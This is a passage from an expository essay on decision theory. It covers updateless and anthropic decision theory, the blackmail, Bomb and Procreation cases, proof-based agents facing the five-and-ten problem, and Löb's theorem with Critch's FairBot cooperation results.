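
EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, *E*) × U(*E*)

where *E* is a way the world's programs might run, M(*f*, *E*) is the probability that they run that way if the agent implements *f*, and U is utility. It then finds the table with the highest value and, whatever input arrives, returns the entry for that input. As long as it remembers the table, it never needs to calculate an expected utility again.

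Wei Dai listed two problems he had not solved: how to assign probabilities to unproved mathematical facts, and how to translate someone's preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. UDT also faces the No-mega problem, because its advice depends on initial weights that the theory does not determine.

### Deciding for all the copies at once

The simulation argument requires the chooser to have a credence that she is the simulation, and the two main rules of anthropic reasoning give different values for it. Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, proposed doing without this credence. On his proposal, agents who will all decide alike should ask which shared decision would be best, using only the probabilities an outside observer would assign to each possible world.

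He illustrated this with the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her on Monday only. On tails they wake her on Monday, make her forget that awakening, and wake her again on Tuesday. Philosophers disagree about whether she should think, on waking, that the probability of heads is 1/2 or 1/3. Armstrong instead has the experimenters offer her a coupon at each awakening that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. He asks for the highest price *x* she should pay for it.

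If Beauty adds up the gains from every awakening, tails brings 2(1 − *x*) and heads brings −*x*. Her expected gain is

½ × 2(1 − *x*) + ½ × (−*x*) = 1 − 3*x*/2

so she should buy at any price below £2/3. If she averages over the awakenings, tails brings only 1 − *x*. Her expected gain is then

½ × (1 − *x*) + ½ × (−*x*) = ½ − *x*

and she should buy below £1/2. She acts in the first case like someone who thinks that the probability of tails is 2/3, and in the second like someone who thinks it is 1/2. But both calculations use the same even odds for the coin. The difference comes from what she values.

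If Beauty averages over everybody she cares about, the most she will pay oddly depends on how many of those people are outside the experiment. With *n* people outside it, setting her expected gain to zero gives a top price of 2(1 + *n*)/(4 + 3*n*), which is £0.50 when *n* is 0, about £0.65 when *n* is 10, and close to £2/3 when *n* is large. The anthropic rule that yields 1/2 has a similar defect, since its answers change with the group of observers counted. Armstrong traces both effects to the same source.

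Selfish copies are harder to handle. Armstrong considers a version in which the experimenters create one person on heads and two on tails. On heads, that person is equally likely to be Sleeping Beauty or an identical person called Snow White. If Beauty cares only about her own body, she loses *x* in a quarter of cases, gains 1 − *x* in half, and is indifferent to the remaining quarter, in which only Snow White exists. She would therefore pay up to £2/3. If she regards whoever exists on heads as herself, she would pay only up to £1/2. Armstrong concludes that selfishness is not a stable idea when people can be copied.

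*Sleeping Kelly* (2025) considers a Beauty who wants her wealth to grow as fast as possible, a common goal for gamblers who reinvest their winnings. She would place the same bets whether she planned them on Sunday or chose them on waking, and nobody could sell her a series of bets that guarantees a loss. She would put some of her money into Armstrong's coupons at any price below £2/3, because on tails she wakes twice and her wealth is multiplied each time.

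Armstrong introduced "linkings" to extend the approach to agents who aren't exact copies. A linking is a restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents could reach, such as "we will both decide alike". It is self-confirming if the agents' decisions make it true when both believe it. An agent that follows anthropic decision theory accepts any self-confirming linking with others who would do the same, then maximises expected utility assuming the linking holds. Armstrong describes the theory as the anthropic version of UDT.

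This removes the simulation argument's difficulty with selfish choosers. If the simulated chooser and the real one are linked, either both take one box or both take two. The real chooser gets $1,000,000 if both take one box and $1,000 if both take two. If the simulated chooser is shut down after choosing, she gets nothing either way. Someone who might be either of them therefore does better by taking one box, whatever probability she gives to being the simulation and however little she cares about the other.

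A causal decision theorist will not accept the linking, because neither choice causes the other. Armstrong thinks that causal decision theory itself amounts to accepting a different linking, in which each agent decides as if independently of the rest. This linking is self-confirming, since agents who all believe it will act accordingly. He therefore claims only that agents who follow anthropic decision theory can make gains that others miss, not that rationality requires everyone to follow it.

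### Blackmail and procreation

Paying Omega costs $100, but critics of policy-based theories look for cases in which following the best policy leads to a far greater loss. Schwarz, who had reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, offered one about blackmail. Donald has done something that would ruin him if it came out. Stormy can expose him, though doing so would hurt her too, and she is extremely good at predicting who will pay. If Donald is the kind of person who refuses, she will probably leave him alone. But she has now blackmailed him, he can escape ruin by paying $1, and he will never face anything similar again. Under FDT he should refuse. Schwarz finds this insane, because Donald can no longer choose not to be blackmailed.

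The value of refusing, judged in advance, depends heavily on how reliably the blackmailer picks out people who would pay. Suppose ruin would cost Donald $1,000,000, and Stormy approaches 99 percent of the people who would pay and 1 percent of those who would not.

| | Before Stormy decides | After she has blackmailed him |
|---|---|---|
| Pay, if the price is $100,000 | −$99,000 | −$100,000 |
| Pay, if the price is $1 | −$0.99 | −$1 |
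| Refuse, at either price | −$10,000 | −$1,000,000 |

If Stormy demands $100,000, refusing is the better policy. If she demands $1, as in Schwarz's example, refusing is far worse, even as a policy chosen in advance. It becomes better only if she wrongly approaches fewer than about one in a million of the people who would refuse. The example is therefore a problem for FDT only if she is that accurate. Schwarz can stipulate such accuracy, but few blackmailers could achieve it.

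The LessWrong user dxu replied that Donald shouldn't assume he is the real Donald. If he would refuse, he is very probably a hypothetical Donald in Stormy's reasoning, and his refusal keeps the real one safe. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he could do would make him merely hypothetical.

Schwarz has another explanation of why refusing seems attractive. Someone designing an agent could give it a vengeful streak, so that it would rather bring Stormy down than submit. It would then refuse under CDT, and blackmailers would avoid it. Likewise, an agent that cares about its twin will cooperate with it in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Schwarz admits that such an agent still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that situation almost never occurs. His proposal changes what the agent wants, so it doesn't help a Donald who simply wants to keep his money and reputation.

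Schwarz's Procreation case, in which a man's father faced the same choice about having children, doesn't need a predictor. Suppose a happy childless life is worth 100, a miserable life with children 20, and never having existed 0, and there is a 90 percent chance that the father would have chosen whatever FDT recommends. Under FDT, the man values "have children" at 20 and "don't have children" at 0.1 × 100 = 10, so he has them. But he already exists, so he would have got 100 by not having children.

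One commenter on Schwarz's blog thought the story was inconsistent because, if the father had the same reason to have children, so did the grandfather, and the explanation never reaches an ancestor who had children for a reason of his own. Schwarz replied that he meant the dependence to be only probable, which makes the story coherent. Heighn, in *The omnizoid—Heighn FDT Debate #1*, called the problem unfair and held that people who follow FDT have children and live, while people who follow CDT have none and so don't exist. This changes the example, because Schwarz specified that the father followed FDT, so a son who follows CDT does exist and is happier.

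A reader of the later debate suggested that critics use Parfit's hitchhiker instead. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if he predicts that the man will pay him on arrival. Once in the city, the man can keep his money, much as Schwarz's son can stay childless. But the driver is predicting the man's own decision, so nobody can object that the man suffers for someone else's decision. FDT's answer is also much easier to defend in this case, since many people think the man should pay.

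### Bomb

MacAskill's example, Bomb, makes the loss extreme. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor simulated her and put the bomb in Left if and only if it predicted she would take Right. It is wrong only once in 10²⁴ cases. It left a note saying that it predicted Right and put the bomb in Left. She is the last person in the universe and will never meet another predictor, so she can't benefit later from a reputation or a habit.

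MacAskill argues that, under FDT, she should take Left. If her decision function returned "Left", the simulation would almost certainly have returned it too, and there would be no bomb. Suppose she would give up $1 billion to avoid burning to death.

| | Before the predictor fills the boxes | After she has seen the bomb |
|---|---|---|
| Take Left | −$0.000000000000001 | −$1,000,000,000 |
| Take Right | −$100 | −$100 |

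Heighn points out that Left is the better policy in advance unless she values her life at more than $100 trillion trillion. But once she can see the bomb, Right is better by almost $1 billion.

MacAskill thinks only the second column matters. He proposes a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who knows exactly what each act will bring should choose the act that brings the most. FDT violates this principle here, while CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100. If a defender of FDT objects that nobody is ever completely certain, MacAskill answers that a similar principle would cover near-certainty.

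Demski defended the first column. The description of Bomb includes the predictor's error rate, so it implies that things could have gone differently, and he thinks a decision theory should be judged across all the possibilities. His rule is that a decision problem must come with a definite procedure for putting agents into it. Any procedure that makes this predictor reliable will almost never put an agent who would take Left in front of a bomb.

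The first column also depends on what the simulated agent sees, which MacAskill did not specify and a commenter on his critique asked about. If she sees an empty Left box, she takes it, so the predictor forecasts Left. An agent who finds a bomb then knows that the predictor has made its one mistake, and under UDT she should take Right. Her policy is "Left if it is empty, Right if it has a bomb", and it costs her $100 only when the predictor errs. Under UDT, she should take Left and burn only if the simulated agent sees the same bomb and reads the same note.

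*Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, a LessWrong post from August 2025, defends taking Left on that second reading. It starts from a case called Identical Rooms, in which Omega tosses a coin and puts you in one of two identical white rooms with a box. Taking the box wins $10,000 if the coin landed heads and loses $100 if it landed tails. Taking it is worth $4,950 on average, and asking what you should do if the coin landed tails is pointless, because you can't tell whether it did. According to the post, the agent in Bomb likewise can't tell whether she is real or simulated, so she doesn't know that she will burn when she takes Left.

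Readers of the post found two weaknesses. One reader changed the story so that the predictor analyses the agent's brain instead of simulating it. Her function still determines the forecast, so FDT still recommends Left, but she no longer has reason to suspect that she is a simulation. The defence therefore covers only some of the cases in which FDT gives this advice. The second weakness is that nobody can say which policy is best without knowing when notes appear and how often they are true. An agent might find no note, a note that forecasts Left or a note that forecasts Right, so she has eight policies to compare instead of two. Under some of them she does the opposite of what the note forecasts, and a predictor that always left such an agent a truthful note could not be wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases.

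A little doubt about the story can also reverse the advice. With the values above, Right becomes the better policy once there is more than about a 1 in 10 million chance that the bomb would be there whatever her decision function was. Any real person would have at least that much doubt about a dead stranger's note, so under UDT she should take Right. Bomb therefore doesn't show that people who follow UDT would be dangerous to themselves in practice, though in principle they are committed to taking the bomb if they fully believe the story, on the second reading.

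### Rational acts and useful dispositions

A long exchange on LessWrong centred on Bomb. In August 2023 the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who posts there as omnizoid, attacked Yudkowsky's decision theory and invited someone to debate him. Heighn accepted and began with one of Bentham's Bulldog's cases, about blackmail. Each year a blackmailer picks one victim, and the chance that he picks someone who would refuse to pay is one in a googol (10¹⁰⁰). Bentham's Bulldog thought it absurd that the rare victim who would refuse should do so. Heighn thought refusal was right, but added in a comment collected in *All of Heighn's Comments + Replies* that the case had to specify that the blackmailer's choice depends on the victim's decision function. Otherwise, refusing wouldn't prevent anything, and FDT would recommend paying.

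Bentham's Bulldog replied in *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* that nearly all of Heighn's objections made the same mistake. Nobody denies that people who refuse blackmail or take one box tend to do better, but in his view that shows which kind of agent it is good to be, whereas a decision theory is supposed to identify the rational act. A reader suggested that he stop using the word "rational" and say what he was trying to achieve. The reader thought the choice between FDT and CDT was easy if FDT leaves people better off and CDT only lets them call themselves rational. In his final post, *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory*, Bentham's Bulldog reduced the dispute to four disagreements, the first of which was whether the rational act can differ from what the best kind of agent would do.

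MacAskill proposes a "global" version of CDT that applies the same standard to acts, characters, rules and anything else that has effects. On his view, it can be right to become someone who refuses blackmail, because that deters blackmailers, and also right to pay when a blackmailer turns up anyway. A causal theorist can therefore get most of the practical advice that makes FDT attractive. But if she has become someone who refuses and can still give in, the theory's only guidance is that giving in would be the better act.

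Bentham's Bulldog (2026), in *Functional decision theory not even wrong also wrong*, returned to the subject with a case in which the benefit is entirely in the past. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor with 99.9 percent accuracy simulates each person and wakes only those who, thirty years later, will painfully cut off one of their own legs for no further benefit. Let W be the value of waking up and L the harm of losing a leg. In advance, a policy of cutting is worth 0.999 × (W − L) and a policy of not cutting is worth 0.001 × W, so cutting is better unless losing a leg is almost as bad as never waking. Thirty years later, the person has already had the benefit of waking, and cutting is worth −L. Bentham's Bulldog thinks it is plainly irrational to cut. Unlike Bomb, the example doesn't depend on a rare mistake by the predictor, since someone who follows the policy will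 almost certainly gain decades of life because of it and then lose a leg.

That makes it a fairer test than Bomb. A defender can say that the people who keep their legs are almost all still asleep. Bentham's Bulldog can answer that this person is already awake, and that keeping the leg won't change that. They accept each other's arithmetic but disagree about whether the value a choice had before an observation can be a reason to make that choice afterwards. More examples of the same kind are unlikely to settle this disagreement.

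*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment*, from July 2026, concludes that the debate has reached an impasse. It suggests reading the LessWrong theories as "commitment theory", arguing that their aim differs from that of academic decision theory. A causal decision theorist could accept much of such a theory, since she would gladly commit before a forecast if she had the chance. The two sides would then disagree only about people like Nesov's chooser, who never had that chance and must decide whether to act as though they had committed.

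## Writing the chooser and the predictor as programs

An agent that chooses its algorithm's output or its policy has to work out what would happen if its program returned something other than what it actually returns. With Yudkowsky's graphs, the person drawing the graph has to work this out. In Wei Dai's theory, a "mathematical intuition" module does it, but nobody has fully specified that module. In 2010 some LessWrong writers began representing the chooser, the predictor and the boxes as computer programs, so that the consequences of a choice could be proved.

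### Newcomb's problem as code

cousin_it (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, wrote the problem as a program called `world()`, which calls another program, `agent()`, and returns the money the agent gets. The agent returns 1 to take one box and 2 to take both. With the variables renamed, the code is roughly this:

```
def world():
    small = 1000
    large = 1000000 if agent() == 1 else 0
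    return large if agent() == 1 else large + small
```

The third line is the forecast and the last line is the choice. Both run `agent()`, the same deterministic program, so they get the same answer, and `world()` can return only 1,000,000 or 1,000. The other two sums in the usual table, 0 and 1,001,000, would require `agent()` to return different answers in the two lines.

The agent can read the code of both programs. It searches, up to a fixed length, for formal proofs of sentences of the form

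`agent() == A` implies `world() == U`

The agent then picks the proved sentence with the largest U and returns the corresponding A. In Newcomb's problem, the agent can prove from the code of `world()` that returning 1 implies U = 1,000,000 and that returning 2 implies U = 1,000, so it returns 1.

The agent doesn't need to be told where its copies are. A commenter pointed out that `world()` might call `agent1()` for the forecast and `agent2()` for the choice, while the agent knows itself only as `agent3()`. If it can prove that the three programs are equivalent, it still takes one box. Critics of the simulation argument doubted that an agent could find its copies in the world, but this agent does so by searching for proofs. This method is limited to what the agent can prove, and it could prove nothing useful about a forecast based on bowling scores, because such a forecast doesn't follow from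 anyone's source code.

### Why the false premises do no harm

The agent reasons from two premises, "I return 1" and "I return 2", and one of them must be false. In formal logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false. Since the agent returns 1, the sentence "if I return 2, I get a billion dollars" is true. An agent that acted on every true sentence of this kind would have no sound basis for choosing.

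This agent acts only on sentences it can prove. Suppose it could prove two different payoffs for taking both boxes. Taking both would then imply a contradiction, and a contradiction implies anything, so with a few more steps it could prove that taking both yields a billion dollars. It would take both boxes and get $1,000, so a false statement would be provable in arithmetic. If arithmetic is sound and the length limit leaves room for those extra steps, each act has only one provable payoff. The agent can't use this argument to predict its own choice, because it would have to prove that arithmetic is consistent. Gödel showed that a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove this about itself.

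Replacing proofs with probabilities removes the protection. In a commenter's example, the world pays 1,000 for act 1 and 5 for act 2. The agent consults a module that assigns 99 percent probability to each of two conditionals: "if the agent takes act 1, it gets 1" and "if the agent takes act 2, it gets 5". The agent takes act 2 and gets 5. Both conditionals are now true, the first because the agent did not take act 1, so the module would get full marks if graded only on accuracy. Wei Dai's theory relies on a module of this kind, and the example suggests that an accurate module would not be enough to ensure good choices.

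### The five-and-ten problem

Even proofs can mislead an agent that stops at the first one that seems to settle the matter. Suppose an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill. It takes the ten unless it finds, within its length limit, a proof of this sentence:

*If I take the five, I get $5, and if I take the ten, I get $0.*

If the limit is large enough, the agent finds a proof of the sentence and takes the $5, even though the sentence seems plainly false and the precaution therefore looks harmless. The sentence is then true, because the agent gets $5 and never takes the $10.

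The proof exists because of a theorem by the logician Martin Löb. Write □*p* for "*p* is provable" in a system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Löb's theorem says:

If the system proves □*p* → *p*, then it proves *p*.

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove □*p* → *p* ("if *p* is provable, then *p* is true") only if it can also prove *p*. This is surprising because □*p* → *p* means only that a proof of *p* can be relied on, so one might expect a trustworthy system to prove it for every *p*. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unproved conjecture. If the system could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, it is true", it could also prove the hypothesis itself.

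For the two bills, let *p* be the sentence the agent is looking for. If a short enough proof of *p* exists, the agent finds it and takes the five, which makes *p* true. Anyone can prove this much from the agent's code, so by Löb's theorem *p* is provable. (An agent with a length limit needs a version of the theorem for proofs of limited length, which Critch supplied.)

LessWrong writers call such proofs spurious, though they contain no error. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, cousin_it (2012) credits Benja Fallenstein with first noticing the problem and describes an agent that accepts proofs from outside. A malicious helper gives the agent a valid proof that some bad act is best, and the agent checks the proof and does the act.

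One remedy is to make the agent impossible for its own proof system to predict. cousin_it (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, which builds on ideas of Vladimir Nesov's, gives the agent three steps:

1. If the system proves that the agent will not do some act, do that act.
2. For each act, find a payoff that the system proves would follow from it.
3. Do the act with the highest payoff.

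The first step is known as "playing chicken with the universe". If the system proved that taking the ten yields $0, it could combine this with the obvious proof that taking the ten yields $10 and conclude that the agent won't take the ten. The first step would then make the agent take it, so the system would have proved something false. A sound system therefore never proves that taking the ten yields $0. By the same reasoning, the system can prove only the two expected payoffs in Newcomb's problem, so the agent takes one box.

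No real computer could run this agent, because it needs a halting oracle to search all proofs without a length limit. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that reports whether any given program will ever stop. The agent also needs a provable payoff for every act. If one is missing, its instructions don't specify which act to choose.

### What would follow from an act the program won't take

These agents treat a provable conditional as a guide to what would happen, but a provable conditional can be wrong about that. A reader of the oracle post suggested counting a conditional as silly if its shortest proof goes through a proof that its premise is false. cousin_it answered that someone could defeat this test by rigging the formal system to make some proofs longer than others. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant later proposed an informal conjecture that also linked proof length with genuine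 counterfactuals. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* gives a counterexample that uses another choice between five and ten.

In this example, act 2 yields 5. Act 1 yields 10 if Peano arithmetic is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes act 1 only if Peano arithmetic proves that act 1 yields 10. Suppose it takes act 1.

- Peano arithmetic must then have proved that act 1 yields 10.
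- It can confirm that this proof exists, so it can also prove that the agent takes act 1.
- It can therefore prove that the agent gets 10, and hence that Peano arithmetic is consistent.
- By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system proves its own consistency. So Peano arithmetic is inconsistent, and act 1 pays 0.

All these steps work within Peano arithmetic, so it contains a short proof that act 1 yields 0. The agent takes act 2 and gets 5. But almost every mathematician believes that Peano arithmetic is consistent, so act 1 would surely have yielded 10. The post argues for trusting that intuition over the proof.

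In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) say that what is missing is a theory of *logical counterfactuals*, an account of what would follow if a deterministic algorithm had an output it does not have. They find no satisfactory theory. Graphs with a node for the algorithm would work, but nobody has a general method for drawing them, even when an opponent just copies the agent 80 percent of the time and does the opposite otherwise.

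Proof search avoids graphs, but works only for an agent reasoning about itself. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a program that always outputs "Low", which pays 1, when "Med" would pay 2 and "High" would pay 3. A proof-searching procedure used to find the program's best output can prove that the program never outputs "Med". From this it can prove that outputting "Med" would pay 3 instead of 2, so it may name "Med" as the best choice. The procedure avoids this error when it evaluates its own choice, because it would output "Med" on finding such a proof, contradicting the premise that it never does. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it also counts as an agent with better options.

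Conditional probabilities raise a different problem. An agent that knows its own code and the laws of its world gives probability 0 to every act it won't take, and a probability conditional on an impossible event is undefined. Letting the agent malfunction occasionally would give every act some small probability. But if it would take the best act only when a cosmic ray hit its circuits, then taking that act is evidence of damage, and the agent might benefit from being reset.

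A reader proposed a similar trick for Newcomb's problem, in which each run of the agent has a small chance of being swapped for a random one. Suppose the agent usually takes both boxes, and the runs that produce the forecast and the choice are swapped independently. An accidental one-boxer then almost always finds an empty box, so conditioning on one-boxing gives the causal theorist's answer, which is to take both boxes. Conditioning favors one-boxing only if the two runs are swapped together, which assumes the link that the theory was meant to explain.

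### An agent stronger than its predictor

*Example decision theory problem*, which cousin_it posted in 2011, describes a problem known as "agent simulates predictor". The problem suggests that more computing power can hurt an agent that searches for proofs. Suppose the predictor searches for a proof, up to some length, that the agent takes one box, and fills the opaque box only if it finds one. The agent has far more computing power than the predictor, enough to trace its whole search.

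If the predictor found a proof that the agent takes only the opaque box, the agent could prove that this box was full. It would then prove that taking both boxes yields $1,001,000 and take both, so the predictor would have proved a falsehood. A sound predictor therefore finds no proof and leaves the box empty. The agent proves this too, and that taking one box yields $0 while taking both yields $1,000, so it takes both. The predictor is right to leave the box empty, even though it is much weaker than the agent.

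A commenter on *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* conceded that two-boxing may be correct in two formal versions of the problem, because the agent's proof system can't prove that the predictor's is consistent. They still found it worrying that the agent proves one-boxing yields $0 and can't prove it yields $1,000,000.

The agent is much like someone who looks into a transparent box, except that it calculates the contents instead of seeing them. Under updateless decision theory, an agent doesn't revise its plan based on what it sees. To get the million here, it would also have to ignore some of what it has calculated, and the predictor would have to be able to prove that the agent would do so. This is hard to make precise, because an agent has to do some calculation before it can compare any policies, and the theory doesn't specify which results the agent must ignore.

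Soares and Fallenstein describe a two-player version from a 2011 post by Vladimir Slepnev. A human and an agent that can fully simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number they wrote in dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human expects the agent to foresee whatever he writes, so he writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1. Although it predicts perfectly, it earns $1 and the human earns $9. The agent may be mistaken to treat the human's number as settled, because he chose it by thinking about how the agent would respond.

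### Programs that cooperate by proof

Critch applied Löb's theorem to a game in which each player is a program that can read the other's source code. In his Prisoner's Dilemma, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets 0. Moshe Tennenholtz had shown in 2004 that a program can secure cooperation by cooperating only with exact copies of itself, but such a program would defect against a copy that differed by a single comment.

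Critch's program, FairBot, searches for a proof, at most *k* characters long, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects. So if its proof system is sound, it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

When FairBot plays against a copy of itself, each program seems to need proof that the other will cooperate, which depends on whether the other finds proof that the first will cooperate, and so on without end. Neither program has an instruction to move first, so it looks as though both searches will run out and both programs will defect. Critch and his colleagues later asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what would happen, and around 95 percent gave that answer.

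Two FairBots cooperate with each other if *k* is large enough. Let *p* be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If a proof of *p* with at most *k* characters exists, both programs find it and cooperate, so *p* is true. This conditional follows from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem *p* is provable. The programs therefore find a proof and cooperate.

Löb's proof avoids the endless regress with a sentence that refers to itself. Call it Ψ:

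*If this sentence is provable, both programs cooperate.*

1. Suppose Ψ is provable. The system can then prove what Ψ says, and it can also confirm that Ψ is provable.
2. Putting these together, it can prove that both programs cooperate. The programs find that proof and cooperate.
3. So if Ψ is provable, both programs cooperate. But that is just what Ψ says, so steps 1 and 2 have proved Ψ.
4. Since Ψ is provable, both programs cooperate.

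The only fact about the programs in this argument is that they cooperate when they find a proof of cooperation.

### What the bounded theorem adds

Earlier papers by Mihály Bárász, Patrick LaVictoire and others had found this kind of cooperation among idealised agents that can search through proofs of any length. No computer can do that, and the argument might fail under a length limit, because each step adds characters and the final proof must fit within the limit it refers to.

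Critch proved that it does fit. Write □ₙ*p* for "*p* has a proof of at most *n* characters", and let *p*(*k*) be a statement about a number *k*, such as "two FairBots with limit *k* cooperate". Let *f*(*k*) be a length limit that grows sufficiently faster than the logarithm of *k*. The theorem says:

If the system proves, for all *k*, that □_{f(k)} *p*(*k*) → *p*(*k*), then for some threshold *K* it proves *p*(*k*) for all *k* above *K*.

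The logarithm comes from the number of digits needed to write *k*. One general proof covers every large *k*, and applying it to a particular *k* adds little more than those digits. A limit of a billion characters takes only ten digits to write, so for large limits the proof needs only a small part of the available space. The theorem doesn't give a value for *K*, and two FairBots with limits below *K* may well defect.

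The result extends beyond exact copies. Critch calls a program fair if it cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, with a limit on proof length that allows for the size of the opponent's code. Any two fair programs cooperate with each other once their limits are large enough, even if different people wrote them in different languages.

This bears on the agent that was too strong for its predictor. If filling the box counts as cooperation by the predictor, and taking one box as cooperation by the chooser, then the predictor is a FairBot, since it fills the box when it proves that the chooser will take one. The chooser can be a FairBot too, taking one box if it can prove that the opaque box is full and both boxes otherwise. By Critch's theorem, the predictor then fills the box and the chooser takes only that box, even if the chooser has vastly more computing power.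 So the earlier agent loses the million because it uses what it proves about the box to pick the act with the higher payoff, not simply because it has more power. FairBot's programmer wrote the one-boxing in, much as an agent can bind itself before a forecast, and didn't derive it from a rule for getting the most money.

Critch presents FairBot as a challenge to causal decision theory. Suppose the two programs run in separate rooms and print their answers at the same moment. What one prints can't affect what the other prints, so a causal theorist would say that FairBot should print "defect" and get 3 instead of 2. Critch answers that no program can get 3 against FairBot, because FairBot never cooperates with a defector. The causal theorist can agree and still recommend FairBot to a programmer, because the programmer's choice of code affects what the opponent reads. She disagrees only in treating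 the printing as a second choice, and it is not obvious that a program has such a choice if it can't depart from its code.

### Surprises and open problems

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, call this field open-source game theory and compare several programs of the same type. They rename FairBot DUPOC, for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation". Its mirror image, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent will defect. Two copies of CUPOD defect against each other, even though CUPOD seems more generous than DUPOC because it never defects against a cooperator. If a proof existed that the two copies defect, they would find it and defect, so by the bounded theorem the proof exists.

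| Program | Rule | Against a copy, with a large limit |
|---|---|---|
| DUPOC | Cooperate only on proof that the opponent cooperates | Both cooperate |
| CUPOD | Cooperate unless there is proof that the opponent defects | Both defect |
| CIMCIC | Cooperate only on proof that "if I cooperate, so does my opponent" | Both cooperate |
| DIMCID | Cooperate unless there is proof that "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" | Both defect |

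CIMCIC is the closest of the four to cousin_it's agents, since it tries to prove what its own action implies. It also has a version of the chicken rule. If it could prove that it was going to defect, "if I cooperate, so does my opponent" would follow immediately, and it would cooperate.

The results extend to programs whose choices are partly random. A random version of DUPOC cooperates with probability *q* if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with probability at least *q*. If the limit on proof length is large enough and *q* is at least 0.5, two copies both cooperate with probability at least 2*q* − 1. At *q* = 0.9 this lower bound is 80 percent, or 81 percent if their random numbers are independent.

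Some simple pairings remained unsolved in 2022. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC would defect against CUPOD while CUPOD cooperated, but they couldn't prove it. The obvious argument from symmetry fails because swapping "cooperate" and "defect" in the two programs' code doesn't change the proof checker, so the programs aren't exact mirror images. A proof would have to show that one program's search runs out while the other program can't prove that the search runs out. CUPOD against CIMCIC and DUPOC against DIMCID were also unsolved.

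Another of their ten open problems concerns a program called PrudentBot. When facing a program that cooperates with everyone, DUPOC cooperates, though DUPOC could get 3 by defecting. PrudentBot defects against that program and gets the 3, but still cooperates with programs that would punish defection. LaVictoire and colleagues had designed PrudentBot for unlimited proof search, and nobody had shown that a version with a limit on proof length exists.

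### Proof and simulation as ways of predicting

A more direct way to predict the other program is to run it, as Aaronson's predictor does. This works when only one side predicts. If two programs each begin by running the other, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and neither ever stops. cousin_it had noticed in 2009 that a chooser who tried to simulate Omega simulating her would face the same regress.

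Caspar Oesterheld's program avoids endless simulation by cooperating outright with a small probability, say 1 percent, and otherwise running its opponent and copying what the opponent does. When it plays against a copy of itself, the chain of simulations ends after about 100 steps on average, when one program cooperates outright, and every program above it then cooperates too. However, a program that always defects can exploit it about once in 100 games.

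Oesterheld argues that this takes less computation than searching for proofs. A program that tries every string of characters in order may never finish in practice, because 50 symbols can form about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 characters. Critch and colleagues reply that the order of the search makes no difference to their theorems. If both programs try the proof of mutual cooperation first, they finish in a fraction of a second. Critch and colleagues conjectured that an ordinary computer could run two DUPOCs with existing proof software until they cooperated, and left open how much the two programs could differ before this stopped working.

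Neither method can predict every opponent. Suppose one program is written to match its opponent's move and the other is written to avoid a match. No pair of moves satisfies both, so the two programs cannot both predict perfectly. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) points out that modelling both the players and their environment as ordinary programs fails for this kind of reason. The paper defines an imaginary oracle that can answer questions about programs that consult the same oracle, and that avoids the contradiction by answering some questions at random.

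A predictor that finds a proof about the chooser doesn't need to run her program, so the simulation argument gives her no reason to take one box. A proof-searching agent still takes one box if it can prove that the box is full only if it does so, whether the predictor ran its code or only reasoned about it.

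## Learning from repeated play that the predictor succeeds

The choosers discussed so far mostly play once and are given a correct description of the predictor. An agent that kept meeting predictors would have to judge them from its own record of wins and losses. Stuart Armstrong argued in 2020 that a causal decision theory (CDT) agent can't do this, because it can lose to a predictor any number of times and still expect to win the next round.

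### A game that a CDT agent never leaves

Armstrong wanted a simpler example of CDT failing than Death in Damascus, and a clearer one than Newcomb's problem, where many people don't think two-boxing is a mistake. In *Predictors exist: CDT going bonkers… forever*, the player says "zero", "one" or "leave". Leaving ends the game. If the player names a number and it matches the forecast made by Omega, a perfect or nearly perfect predictor, the player loses 1 unit of utility and plays again. If the number doesn't match, the player gains 3 and the game ends.

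An agent that follows evidential or functional decision theory (EDT or FDT) tries a few rounds, finds that it can't trick Omega, and leaves. A CDT agent works out which number Omega is more likely to have forecast and says the other one. If *q* is the probability it gives to the likelier forecast, its expected gain from the round is

3*q* − (1 − *q*) = 4*q* − 1

With only two numbers to forecast, *q* is at least 0.5, so playing always seems to be worth at least 1, and leaving is worth 0.

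Suppose the agent estimates the odds of the next forecast from the earlier ones, adding one imaginary forecast of each kind so that it starts at even odds. When the odds are even, the agent says "one".

| Round | Probability it gives to a forecast of "zero" | It says | Expected gain | Total after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | "one" | 1.00 | −1 |
| 2 | 1/3 | "zero" | 1.67 | −2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | "one" | 1.00 | −3 |
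| 4 | 2/5 | "zero" | 1.40 | −4 |
| 5 | 1/2 | "one" | 1.00 | −5 |
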